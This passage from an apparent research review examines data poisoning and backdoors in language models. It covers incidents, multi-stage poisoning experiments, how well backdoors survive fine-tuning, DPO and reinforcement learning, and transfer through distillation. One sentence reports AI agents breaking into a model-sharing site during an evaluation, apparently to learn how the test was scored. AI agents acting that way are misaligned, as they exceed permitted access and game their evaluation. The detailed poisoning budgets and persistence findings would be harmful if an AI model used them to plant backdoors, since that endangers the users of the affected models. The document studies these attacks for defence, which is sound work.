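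A separate attack on LiteLLM followed in October. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the company had accidentally published a key in May and removed the file, but failed to cancel the key. An unidentified attacker used it to distribute another credential-stealing version, which users downloaded about 49,000 times. Within hours, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud accounts could access. Again, there is no sign of altered training data.

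These attacks support Hershkovitz's claim that attackers work together. A Google analyst told Krebs on Security that TeamPCP was "a peer community of individually-skilled actors", and TeamPCP offered to buy access from hackers who took part in a contest it ran. But the participants were after money, and they used only one route, getting from Trivy to Mercor by repeating the same kind of supply-chain attack. The last known step was a download.

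### Malicious files on model-sharing sites

Public model-sharing sites have a problem with malicious uploads, but most of these are not poisoned models. In February 2024, the security company JFrog reported finding about a hundred models on Hugging Face that could run harmful code on a user's computer when loaded. JFrog called this a "silent backdoor", using "backdoor" in its older sense of a hidden way into a computer. Such code need not affect the model's answers.

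The known cases reflect what scanners look for more than what attackers do. Malicious code leaves recognisable patterns in a file, while a false claim, such as the one about the moon landing in *PoisonGPT*, is spread across millions of ordinary-looking numbers. A site's scanners could detect all malicious code without detecting any altered facts, so the lack of confirmed poisoned models in the wild is only weak evidence that there are none.

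Someone who broke into Hugging Face could alter the models it hosts without having to persuade anyone to trust a new account. OpenAI agents broke into the site in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation, but the evaluator METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. That conclusion gives no particular reason to think they altered hosted models or datasets, though it doesn't rule it out.

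### The ByteDance intern

The best-known insider case comes from ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, it confirmed that it had dismissed an intern that August for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. Rumours had spread on Chinese social media that the interference affected more than 8,000 graphics processors and caused tens of millions of dollars in losses. ByteDance called these reports exaggerated and said that its commercial products and large language models were unaffected.

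In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), alleging that the intern had tampered with code. The reports do not establish that a court accepted the allegation or the amount claimed.

Changing the training code is also different from changing the training data. An intern who makes training runs crash or give bad results has sabotaged the project but hasn't taught the model anything in particular. The case is not confirmed data poisoning, but it is good evidence that a junior employee can get close enough to a training run to disrupt it, and that a large company may take some time to find out why.

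Employers are also more likely to notice a failed experiment than a well-made backdoor, so the public record will overrepresent angry or careless insiders relative to patient ones.

### A patient contributor to ordinary software

An example of a patient attack has to come from outside AI. In 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began contributing to xz-utils, a free compression tool included in most versions of Linux. One overworked volunteer maintained it. Other accounts complained about slow progress and pressed for more help, and investigators later suspected that these accounts were part of the same operation. Jia Tan became a trusted co-maintainer and, in February 2024, released a version with a hidden backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many servers.

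Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor about five weeks later because logins on a test machine took half a second longer than they should. By then the altered version had reached test releases of several Linux systems, but not the stable versions that most servers run. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person. The length and care of the operation led many security specialists to suspect that a state was behind it.

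The case is closer to what Hershkovitz describes than any of the AI incidents are. An outsider gained an insider's authority and then used the supply chain to reach everyone who relied on the project. It shows that somebody was willing to spend more than two years on such an operation and could stay anonymous after it failed.

The xz-utils attack gives less support to the idea that a second route makes an attack more durable. The attacker needed both the maintainer's trust and the distribution system, one after the other, so there was no spare route when Freund found the code. In the earlier arithmetic for two routes, success has probability p² when both are needed.

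The comparison with AI has limits. Once Freund was suspicious, he could examine the software and work out what the hidden code did. Someone suspicious of a model cannot read its weights in the same way, so a similar operation against a training set might last longer. But the xz-utils attacker could run the finished backdoor before releasing it and know that it worked. A contributor who slips poisoned examples into a public dataset can't know whether developers will use them, what else they will train on, or whether the behaviour will survive. Many open datasets do depend on a few volunteers, as xz-utils did, so the comparison holds in that respect.

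### The cases compared

"None reported" in the table means that the public accounts describe no such change or effect, not that an investigator ruled one out.

| Case | Routes used | Training data altered? | Effect on a model shown? | Did it last? | Attacker identified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Web | Possible, but not shown | Chatbots repeated its claims, at least partly through retrieval; no proof of an effect through training | Unknown | Viginum linked the sites to a company in Crimea |
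| Poison Fountain | Web; organisers reportedly work at AI companies | Output from such tools is in Common Crawl; use in training not shown | None reported | Unknown | No |
| False posts on Reddit | Web | None reported | A search summary repeated one claim, probably through retrieval | No; apparently corrected | Only as a public community |
| Trivy, LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026 | Supply chain, repeatedly | None reported; the intruder downloaded data | None reported | Not applicable | Police charged two alleged members of TeamPCP |
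| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Exposed key, then supply chain | None reported | None reported | Not applicable | No |
| Malicious uploads to Hugging Face | Supply chain | None reported; the files carried harmful code | None reported | Not applicable | Mostly not |
| ByteDance intern, 2024 | Insider | Not established; ByteDance alleged tampering with code | ByteDance reported disruption to one research project | Unknown | Yes, according to ByteDance |
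| xz-utils, 2024 (not AI) | Trusted contributor, then supply chain | Not applicable | Not applicable | About five weeks before discovery | No; only a pseudonym |

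## Whether combining routes makes an attack stronger

No public account of a real incident describes poison reaching the same model by two routes, so the evidence on whether combining routes makes an attack stronger comes from experiments. Nearly all of these combine training stages or triggers rather than routes. The researchers insert the poison directly into the datasets, so the experiments don't test delivery.

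### The same trigger in two training stages

Sanderson and colleagues ran the most complete of these experiments, on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and the 1.7-, 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3. They fine-tuned each model on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. To poison this stage, they added a trigger to some of the harmful requests and replaced their refusals with answers that complied.

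The researchers next did preference training on a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. They trained some models with direct preference optimisation (DPO) and others with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning method, using a reward model. To poison either kind of training, they added the same trigger to some prompts and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer counted as the better one. They then tested the finished models on 250 new harmful requests, with and without the trigger, and counted how often the models complied.

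Poisoning 2% of the refusals was enough to make a fine-tuned model comply with more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean preference training of either kind then brought the compliance rate close to zero in all four models.

With DPO on the smallest model, poisoning 1.5% of the preference pairs and none of the refusals gave an attack success rate of 92.8%, while poisoning 1% of the pairs and 0.5% of the refusals gave 100%. Sanderson and colleagues treat both as poisoning 1.5% in total, and conclude that splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages works better than putting it all in one. They add that a larger total in different proportions did worse, with 0.5% of the pairs and 2% of the refusals giving 60.8%.

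### Converting the budget to examples

The budget is fixed only as a sum of percentages of datasets that differ greatly in size. Half a per cent of 4,500 refusals is about 22 examples. Sanderson and colleagues do not state how many preference pairs they had, but they used the same part of the Anthropic collection as Rando and Tramèr, who had about 42,500. If Sanderson and colleagues used all of it, half a per cent is about 210 pairs. Counting examples makes more sense than adding percentages, since Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples predicts success better than their share does.

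| Poisoned refusals | Poisoned preference pairs (estimated) | Total examples (estimated) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 180 (4%) | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 640 (1.5%) | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 850 (2%) | 850 | 100% |
| 22 (0.5%) | 425 (1%) | 450 | 100% |
| 90 (2%) | 210 (0.5%) | 300 | 60.8% |

By this count, the split attack looks even better than Sanderson and colleagues suggest. It used about 450 poisoned examples, compared with 640 for the attack on preference data alone, and had a higher success rate. Poisoning preference data alone reached 100% success only at 850 pairs, so 22 poisoned refusals replaced up to 425 pairs.

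The other comparison no longer supports the paper's point. The supposedly bigger budget of 2.5% contained only about 300 examples, a third fewer than the split of 1.5%. Its success rate may be lower simply because it had half as much poison in the preference data. The same would be true of any preference dataset with more than 13,500 pairs, whatever its exact size.

Examples from the two stages are not equivalent, however. A poisoned refusal gives the model a complete harmful answer to imitate, whereas a poisoned pair only reverses a preference. Sanderson and colleagues also fine-tuned at ten times the learning rate they used for DPO, and a higher learning rate can increase each poisoned example's effect. The comparison uses only one small model, and they don't mention repeating the training. On 250 requests, the gap between 92.8% and 100% is 18 requests, so the direction of the result is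 more certain than its size.

The advantage also shrinks once the attacker has to deliver the poison. Suppose the attacker has an independent 50% chance of poisoning each dataset. The attack on preference data alone then succeeds on about 46% of triggered requests on average (0.5 × 92.8%). The split attack reaches full strength only if both doses arrive, which happens 25% of the time. If only the refusals arrive, it fails, and if only the pairs arrive, it delivers less poison than the single-stage attack would have. An attacker who supplies both datasets avoids this problem but is using only one route.

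### Reinforcement learning needed both doses

With a reward model, Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusals (90 examples) and 5% of the comparisons (about 2,100). Neither had much effect alone, but together they produced a working backdoor in the larger models. As a further check on Llama, they scored the answers with a clean reward model, which tends to give more harmful answers lower scores. The scores for triggered and untriggered requests separated only when both datasets contained poison. With 5% of the comparisons poisoned, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals was enough.

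The attack failed on the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. Even when 10% of the comparisons (about 4,250) were poisoned, the model's answers scored almost the same with and without the trigger. Sanderson and colleagues infer that the attack needs a model above a certain size, but one resistant model out of four is thin evidence for a threshold. The caption to their grid of success rates for this method names the smallest model, but they describe the rates in that grid as high, so the caption probably names the wrong model.

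Poisoning the reward model alone may sometimes be enough. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned 5% of comparisons, and their backdoor reached the finished model, though they used different models and settings. Sanderson and colleagues first trained their model on thousands of refusals, which may have made harmful answers too rare for the poisoned reward model to reinforce.

A simplified model shows why rarity matters so much in one method and so little in the other. Suppose there are only two possible answers to a triggered request, one harmful and one safe. Let q be the probability of the harmful answer, and let

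u = log(q / (1 − q))

so that u is 0 when the two are equally likely and strongly negative when the model almost always refuses. Training pushes u up or down.

In DPO, the harmful answer is already in the dataset. Each poisoned pair pushes u upwards by an amount proportional to

β σ(−β(u − u₀))

where u₀ is the value of u after fine-tuning and β is a setting that controls how far the model may move from its fine-tuned version. At the start u equals u₀, so the push is β/2 no matter how unlikely the harmful answer is. Preference poison can therefore work alone. Poisoned fine-tuning raises u₀, which gives the model a head start and reduces the number of poisoned pairs needed. This fits what Sanderson and colleagues call "additive" collaboration, and also their finding that the split attack took effect earlier in DPO training.

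In reinforcement learning, where the model has to write the harmful answer itself, the average push on u is

q(1 − q)(r_h − r_s)

where r_h and r_s are the scores for the harmful and the safe answer. If q is 0.5, the first part, q(1 − q), is 0.25. If q is 0.001, it is about 0.001, and the push is 250 times weaker. After clean fine-tuning, the model hardly ever writes a harmful answer, so a poisoned reward model has almost nothing to reward. After poisoned fine-tuning, it writes plenty of them, but a clean reward model gives them low scores and drives them out. The backdoor needs a q well above zero and a reward model that prefers the harmful answer, which is why Sanderson and colleagues call the two doses "complementary".

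PPO also penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned version, which helps preserve refusals in a clean model and the backdoor in a poisoned one. None of this explains why the smallest model resisted.

Needing both doses is a disadvantage for an attacker, because both have to arrive. The result is therefore better evidence that developers should test the whole sequence of stages than that attackers would combine stages when they have an easier target.

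### A clean stage in between

Some developers use DPO and then reinforcement learning, so Sanderson and colleagues also ran all three stages in order on the two 8-billion-parameter models, always with 5% of the reward model's comparisons poisoned. When they poisoned the refusals but left the DPO data clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and reinforcement learning with the poisoned reward model did not restore it. A backdoor planted during DPO survived into reinforcement learning, and poisoning all three stages also worked.

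This fits poorly with their claim that clean preference training deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without removing it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor returns when the preference data contains poison, but those two-stage runs had no clean stage between the two poisoned ones. The three-stage run did, and the backdoor didn't return. Some trace of it may have remained without being reinforced, since a reward model is poor at encouraging behaviour that has become very rare, but the experiment doesn't demonstrate that.

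Sanderson and colleagues left out group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), another widely used form of reinforcement learning, which compares several of the model's own answers to each prompt. In the version they consider, an automatic rule scores the answers, so there are no outside preference labels to poison. They acknowledge that other researchers have poisoned GRPO when untrusted computers generated some of the answers, but they assume a single trusted operator.

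That is a good reason not to test preference poison in GRPO, but it doesn't mean that GRPO removes poison from earlier stages. Boisvert and colleagues used GRPO on their backdoored customer-service agent, and it had almost no effect on the backdoor. In the notation above, r_h and r_s were in effect equal, so the reward didn't train the model toward or away from the backdoor.

### Attackers with different triggers

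In all of these stage-by-stage tests, a single attacker used the same trigger throughout. Sanderson and colleagues also simulated two unconnected attackers with different triggers. On Llama, the first attacker poisoned 1% of the refusals and the second poisoned 1% of the DPO pairs. Answers scored an average of 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the first attacker's trigger and −5.23 with the second's. When a request contained both triggers, the scores were similar to those for the second trigger alone.

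In reinforcement learning with a reward model, neither trigger had much effect when 3% of the reward model's comparisons were poisoned. With DPO, the later attacker's trigger had the larger effect. Sanderson and colleagues don't compare these scores with those of a model poisoned by only one attacker, so it isn't clear whether either attacker helped or hindered the other.

Several triggers can share one dataset without much weakening each other. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three language models of 2 to 3 billion parameters on about 5,000 classification examples. They put each of three triggers into 150 of these examples, or 3%. On new tasks, each trigger produced the attacker's chosen label about as often as it did alone, within two percentage points. In Llama, the three rates were 89.5%, 90.1%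 and 91.7% separately, and 88.2%, 90.2% and 91.5% together. A phrase that was not a trigger led to the same wrong label about 20% of the time, so the backdoors added roughly 70 percentage points.

The amplification claimed in the title occurs mostly with incomplete triggers. When the model's internal representations of the triggers were similar, half of a trigger activated the backdoor 70.9% of the time, up from 42.7% when that trigger was the only one planted. The complete trigger's activation rate rose only from 86.8% to 88.2%. With less similar triggers, the rate for half a trigger was 43.0%, so the extra poisoned data alone doesn't explain the gain. One contributor could have planted all of these examples. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that backdoors installed together also resist later cleaning somewhat better, though most of those that survive do so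 only partly.

Experiments on image models gave more mixed results. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In* (Datta, Martinovic and colleagues, 2021), independent attackers contributed to a shared dataset of handwritten digits or small photographs. A lone attacker succeeded 82% to 95% of the time. The success rate fell to 45–55% with two attackers and 3–18% with five.

Dilution explains part of this. The attackers together supplied 60% of the data and each poisoned a fifth of their own contribution, so as their number rose from one to five, each one's poison fell from 12% of the dataset to 2.4%. But 2.4% is more than the 2% of labels that Jha and colleagues changed to get a 99.4% success rate. When all five attackers poisoned 90% of their contributions, none had a success rate above 9%. When only one doubled the share it poisoned, its success rate recovered to 98% on the digits and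 53% on the photographs. The setting for the poisoned share also controls how much of a picture the trigger covers, so these changes don't isolate the effect of quantity.

Other image experiments found less interference. In *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) put up to ten kinds of trigger into one dataset. When the triggers together made up 10% of the CIFAR-10 pictures, or about 500 pictures each for ten triggers, most of them worked well. At 0.2%, or about ten pictures each, some worked and others didn't. When the researchers added the triggers one after another, some overwrote earlier ones, and some activated backdoors belonging to other triggers, which is the closest these studies come to showing one attacker accidentally helping another.

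Whether a new backdoor displaces an old one may depend on whether they have the same target. In *Coward*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) planted two backdoors in an image model, one after the other, each aimed at a different label. The first one's success rate fell steadily as the second took hold, and further than under ordinary continued training. They call this the "collision effect". Earlier researchers had found that backdoors with the same target tend to preserve each other.

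Li, Gu and colleagues suggest that a model handles all triggers as unusual inputs in roughly the same way, so a second trigger confirms what the model has learned if it has the same target and overwrites it if the target is different. They wanted to use this effect in federated learning, where a server could plant a harmless backdoor and suspect any participant whose training erased it. However, they demonstrated the effect itself on only one centrally trained model with one pair of triggers. Their explanation also doesn't cover every case, because the five attackers in the test by Datta and colleagues interfered with each other even though they appear to have shared a target label.

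Backdoors may not interfere with each other if attackers install them by editing a model's weights. *Facial Misrecognition Systems* (2023) reports that attackers could independently edit the same face-recognition model to install several backdoors that barely affected each other. It predicts that backdoors from poisoned data would fade quickly when another attacker trained in a new one. *Coward* later found similar fading for backdoors with different targets.

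A coordinated attacker of the kind Hershkovitz describes can choose a single trigger and goal, so the gains from repeating a trigger across stages are relevant. Unrelated attackers usually can't do this, and these experiments give little reason to expect their attacks to do more than coexist.

### Which combinations researchers have studied

In *SoK*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on colluding attackers, meaning attackers who coordinate so that one attack improves another. They found 28 papers in which poisoning during training helps someone attack the finished model, and 12 in which one attack on a finished model helps another. In a typical example of the first kind, poison makes a model memorise more of its training data, which makes it easier for a second attacker to tell whether a particular person's record was in that data.

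They have no category for two attackers who both act during training, even though they list data providers, code providers, model providers and model trainers among the people who could poison a model. When they extend their framework to three or more attackers, they allow only the first to act during training.

Duddu and colleagues also tested whether poisoning a model's training data helps a thief copy the model by sending it queries and training on the answers. They conclude that it does not, so one attack doesn't automatically help another, even when the attackers cooperate. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the copy's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.9% to 78.9% at the largest number of queries. Most of that drop came from damage to the original model, whose accuracy fell from 87.4% to 78.2%. The copy also agreed with the original less often, 84.4% of the time instead of 89.6%,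 which is better evidence that poisoning made copying harder.

Boundaries between research fields may partly explain the gap. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* describes poisoning before the end of pretraining and poisoning after it as separate lines of work. Boisvert and colleagues tested three ways of poisoning agents on the same sets of tasks, but they report results only for each method on its own.

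A limited search of research papers found no experiment that poisoned one model through two of the three routes (web scraping, the supply chain and insiders) and compared the result with a single-route attack.

| Combination | Tested? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and DPO, same trigger | Yes, by Sanderson and colleagues | Stronger than DPO poison alone, with fewer examples |
| Fine-tuning and reward model, same trigger | Yes, by Sanderson and colleagues | Worked in larger models when neither dose did alone |
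| Several triggers in one text dataset | Yes, by Sivapiromrat and colleagues | Coexistence |
| Several triggers in one image dataset | Yes, by several teams | From coexistence to severe interference |
| Poisoning and an attack on the finished model | Yes, in 28 papers that Duddu and colleagues surveyed | Poison helped the second attack |
| Pretraining and post-training poison | None found | Unknown |
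| Two of the web, supply-chain and insider routes | None found | Unknown |

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) does not close this gap, although it may appear to. It describes two files that accompany a model when a company deploys it. Each looks harmless separately, but together they change the output that users see. The researchers tested this on 15 model deployments without altering any weights or training data, so it is not data poisoning as NIST defines it. Both files also come from the same malicious developer, so the attack has two parts but uses only the supply-chain route. The paper does support the case for testing components together as well as separately.

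### The missing comparison

The most useful experiment would test the pairing that Hershkovitz describes, in which poison from scraped pages and poison from an insider serve the same goal. Working offline, researchers would train four versions of one model: a clean one, one with poison only in the web text, one with poison only in a later dataset, and one with both. Each poisoned version would get the same total number of poisoned examples. The researchers would also report the number of tokens, because a web document and a fine-tuning example can differ greatly in length. They would repeat every run, because a small advantage in a single run could be due to chance.

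This would show whether the two doses strengthen each other once they are in the training data. To find out how often both doses would reach the training data, the researchers would need a second set of models for which the web text first passes through a full curation pipeline.

If the combined version beat the better single-route version with the same amount of poison, the result would support the stronger form of Hershkovitz's claim. If it did no better in the first set of models but failed less often in the second, the extra route would be useful only as a backup. If it had no advantage in either set, the extra route would give the attacker a second chance of being discovered without any benefit.

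## Whether poison survives cleaning and further training

Hershkovitz's argument for using a second route as a backup is strong only if cleaning tends to remove poison that came by a single route from the data, or further training tends to remove it from the model.

### Old copies of corrected pages

A malicious edit timed to get into a Wikipedia snapshot stays there even if volunteers soon correct the live article. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) says such an edit becomes "a piece of internet history". It adds that Common Crawl may contain copies of the same articles, so a developer who replaces an old Wikipedia snapshot with a corrected one could still train on the bad version.

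Poisoned text can also spread through copies of copies. Suppose a prankster changes a public recipe on Monday, a crawler copies the page on Tuesday, and an editor repairs the page on Wednesday. A publisher later selects the best recipes from Tuesday's crawl, and another company translates the selection. Years later, the cookery school could download the bad recipe from the crawl, the selection or the translation. Nobody has to tell the publisher or the translator about the repair, and a search for the prankster's words would miss the translation.

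Hershkovitz adds that if the school deletes the recipe from its crawl, a supplier's collection or a dishonest employee could put it back. Hershkovitz infers this from how people assemble datasets and cites no measured case. The argument is most convincing when the second copy arrives after the school has finished checking, or is worded differently. It is less convincing if the school merges all its sources before searching them, because one search then finds every identical copy.

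### Poison from pretraining

Zhang and colleagues tested whether pretraining poison survives in a finished chatbot by training models of five sizes from scratch, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters. Each model was trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. They then applied clean supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and compared the resulting models with ones trained without poison.

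| Behaviour | Trigger? | Result after clean post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived; up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating a private prompt | Yes | Survived; most models leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Answering harmful requests | Yes | No measurable increase in harmful answers |
| Favouring a product or a false fact | No | Survived as a consistent shift towards the attacker's choice |

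The gibberish backdoor still worked when 0.001% of the tokens (about 1 million) were poison, but did not clearly work at 0.0001% (about 100,000). This fits the results of Souly and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor failed with 100 documents (about 168,000 tokens) and worked with 250 (about 420,000). Souly and colleagues did not put that backdoor through realistic post-training, so the earlier experiment provides some of the missing evidence.

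The 0.1% rate is harder to reach than Zhang and colleagues suggest. They calculate that an attacker could poison up to 0.27% of a training set through Wikipedia alone, assuming that Wikipedia makes up 4.3% of it. In the collection behind Olmo 3, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents. The same calculation gives about 0.004%, which is enough to make a model produce gibberish but far below the 0.1% used in the other three experiments.

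Hubinger and colleagues had reported a more worrying result earlier in 2024, in *Sleeper Agents*. They fine-tuned backdoors directly into models instead of poisoning the pretraining data. According to *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, the backdoors could persist through supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour to correct it. Adversarial training may have made the models better at recognising the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that a backdoor for inserting security flaws into code survived reinforcement learning meant to make the model helpful, honest and harmless. The backdoor became slightly stronger in one configuration, though that may have been noise.

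Zhang and colleagues cite *Sleeper Agents* as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable. They also object that its method required a lot of malicious fine-tuning data, and doubt that a real attacker would have the access to add it between pretraining and safety training. The objection is fair for an attacker who writes web pages, but less so for a supplier, who can fine-tune a model however it likes before giving it away.

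*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* later confirmed that pretraining poison can survive further training, and extended the result from text to actions. Poison again made up 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, and the backdoor made an agent run an attacker's command. In the 4-billion-parameter model, the more effective of two triggers had an attack success rate of 92.0% after clean fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The other trigger's rate after reinforcement learning was 10.5%.

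These figures count a test as a success if the agent ran the command in at least one of 32 attempts. If every attempt in every test has the same chance p of success, the reported rate is 1 − (1 − p)³², and a rate of 92.7% requires a p of only about 8%. Because p varies between tests, its average must be at least that high, but the reported 92.7% is not comparable with a 92.7% success rate on single attempts.

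The wording of the poison mattered more than the size of the model. Documents that stated the backdoor's rule in ordinary prose produced the 92.7% rate, while those that imitated conversations produced 3.2%. The researchers suggest that the model learns a stated rule as knowledge, which clean conversations never contradict, but learns a way of replying from imitated conversations, which later training can overwrite.

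Lower doses had much less effect. In a single run with the weaker trigger, the rate fell from 20.0% to 0.8% when the poison made up 0.01% of the tokens. At 0.0005%, or 2,500 documents, it was 1.4%, a small rise that the researchers attribute to noise. The backdoor survived only weakly, whereas the simpler attack produced gibberish almost every time.

### Poison from a supplier

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a backdoor survives when a customer downloads a model and turns it into a programming agent. The customer fine-tunes the model on 5,000 clean records of successful work, then uses reinforcement learning that rewards solving the task. The backdoor, which makes the agent send out stored credentials, worked in all 100 tests at the start. Fine-tuning cut its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning left the rates at 7%, 20% and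 8%.

The researchers explain the drop by considering a single step of clean training:

L_b(θ − η∇L_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η ∇L_b · ∇L_c

Here θ is the model's weights, η is the step size, L_c is the model's error on clean examples, and L_b is its error on backdoor examples, which is low when the backdoor works. If clean training moves the weights in a direction that weakens the backdoor, the product on the right is negative and L_b rises. A backdoor therefore lasts longer if L_b starts very low, or if clean training happens not to weaken it.

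When Zhan and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter model extra training before release to improve both properties, 74% of attacks succeeded after the customer's fine-tuning and 76% after reinforcement learning. A supplier who controls the weights can therefore make a backdoor more persistent without using a second route. Customers may notice the tampering, however. The clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, but the backdoored versions solved only 5% to 7%, so any customer who knew the original's score would have been suspicious.

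### Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A customer who suspects a backdoor usually can't train against it directly, because the trigger is unknown. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes an indirect method, which is to install a second backdoor with a known trigger and then train the model to ignore that trigger, in the hope that the original backdoor disappears too. In the cookery school, the head might teach the model to mention walruses whenever a question includes a red spoon, then train it to answer red-spoon questions normally. If the method worked, the penguins would disappear as well.

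The researchers tested one model, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, as an agent in simulated household, office and banking tasks. They fine-tuned it on equal numbers of clean records and records in which a trigger led to a harmful action, such as deleting a file or transferring money. The triggers were places, network addresses, languages and a formal tone. These original backdoors activated nearly every time the trigger appeared and almost never without it. The researchers then installed a second backdoor with a different trigger and action. They describe the second action as harmless, but in the experiments it came from the same list of harmful actions, so a customer who stopped halfway through the process could be left with a new harmful backdoor.

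The second backdoor failed to take hold in 15 of 115 experiments. In the other 100, its installation had the following effects on the original:

- It erased 56, by the test that the original trigger caused the original action less than 5% of the time.
- It left 15 working at least half the time.
- It "rerouted" 19, which means that the agent still recognised the trigger but had almost stopped performing the original action. In 8 of these, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action at least half the time.
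- It left 10 partly working.

When both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages, the original never survived intact.

Training the model to ignore the second backdoor removed most of what was left of the original one. After this step, the original backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. That figure overstates how well the method works because, as the researchers note, the runs were skewed towards backdoors that had not fully persisted in the first place.

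They also installed two to four backdoors in the same model at once and then added an unrelated one. The new backdoor erased an original in 28 of 78 cases (36%), compared with 56 of 100 when the original had been installed alone. The researchers suggest that the backdoors reinforce each other, but they did not test this explanation. Most of the additional survivors were rerouted or partly working rather than intact. The gap would be unlikely to arise by chance if the 78 cases were independent, but many come from the same few models, which weakens the evidence.

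When the researchers trained a model to ignore one of its original backdoors, 52 of the 60 others in the same models also fell below 5%. The backdoors may share one learned mechanism that detects a signal and changes the model's behavior. If so, correcting one backdoor directly would weaken them all, but unrelated training would leave the mechanism intact. Removing a backdoor that used network addresses weakened the others least, so the mechanism, if it exists, isn't shared by every type of trigger.

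The researchers call their findings tendencies, not laws. They used one model, one set of simulated tasks and a fixed training schedule. In a small follow-up, they used a different model to write the poisoned examples for five backdoors that had survived. The new versions worked just as well at first, but a second backdoor erased four of the five. The 56% and 36% figures could therefore change considerably with details that no customer would know. And since one supplier can install four backdoors, the experiment provides no evidence about attacks by more than one route.

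### Passing poison to other models

Poison can also persist beyond the model first trained on it, passing to other models through distillation (training a student model on a teacher's output) or through training data that one model writes for another.

Poisoned models rarely produce poisoned content in ordinary use. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) had poisoned models answer questions from ordinary training sets. With existing attacks, at most 1.1% of the answers contained poisoned content, and the figure was usually far lower. The rates were low because no more than 0.24% of the questions in the collections they examined concerned the poisoned subjects.

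They conclude that models trained on such answers are unlikely to be affected. That doesn't follow if the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. The smaller Olmo 3 reasoning model was trained on about 2.3 million examples, so a 0.1% share would be 2,300 poisoned examples. The conclusion is safer for backdoors, since a student model can't learn to connect a behaviour with a trigger that isn't in its training data.

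Liang and colleagues then designed poison to spread into answers on unrelated subjects, and report that it affected the next model about as badly as the first. But in most of their backdoor tests, the poison appeared in over half of the answers to ordinary questions, so a developer who read ten of them would probably notice it.

Distillation can pass on more information than the teacher's written answers contain. In one common form, the student learns to match the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Suppose the cookery school's teacher model becomes slightly more likely to mention penguins when it reads "blue" or "teapot" alone. The teacher may never write "penguin", but a student that copies its probabilities can still learn the connection.

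In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that six existing backdoors mostly failed to pass from teacher to student through distillation. Several were already weak in the teacher, but the success rate of the strongest, from Rando and Tramèr's work, fell from 93.3% in the teacher to 2.0% in the student. The triggers hardly ever occurred in the distillation data. When the researchers built triggers from common words that rarely occur together, the success rate in students reached about 60%.

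*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms of distillation, using triggers of the same kind and a backdoor that made the model refuse requests. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) also studied refusals, but with the trigger added to 150 of the student's 3,000 training prompts.

| Experiment | Trigger in the student's prompts | What the student copied | Success rate in the student |
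|---|---|---|---|
| De Muri and colleagues, existing backdoors | Rarely or never | Probabilities | 0.7% to 5.7% |
| De Muri and colleagues, common words | Mostly as separate words | Probabilities | Up to about 60% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, ordinary prompts | Mostly as separate words | Text only | 0% to 3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues, ordinary prompts | Mostly as separate words | Probabilities | 19% to 85.5% |
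| Sumit and colleagues, smallest student | In 5% of prompts | Text only | 62% |
| Sumit and colleagues, smallest student | In 5% of prompts | Text and probabilities | 95% |

Distillation on written answers therefore seems fairly safe as long as the trigger stays out of the prompts. Sumit and colleagues note that an attacker could both supply the teacher and influence some of the sources a developer collects prompts from. This is closer to a two-route attack than the experiments in the previous section, but the researchers inserted the prompts themselves, so they did not test whether an attacker could deliver them.

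Some students learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone, without a poisoned teacher. Sumit and colleagues also trained students on human answers, but used the refusal as the answer to each of the 150 triggered prompts. When the trigger came at the end of the prompt, two of the three students learned the backdoor almost as well as they did from a poisoned teacher. The smallest student responded to the trigger only about 10% of the time.

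### Why the experiments disagree

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as survival. Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if the poisoned model still differs measurably from a clean one. By that standard, the slant Graf and colleagues measured persisted in some models, even though clean fine-tuning removed most of it.

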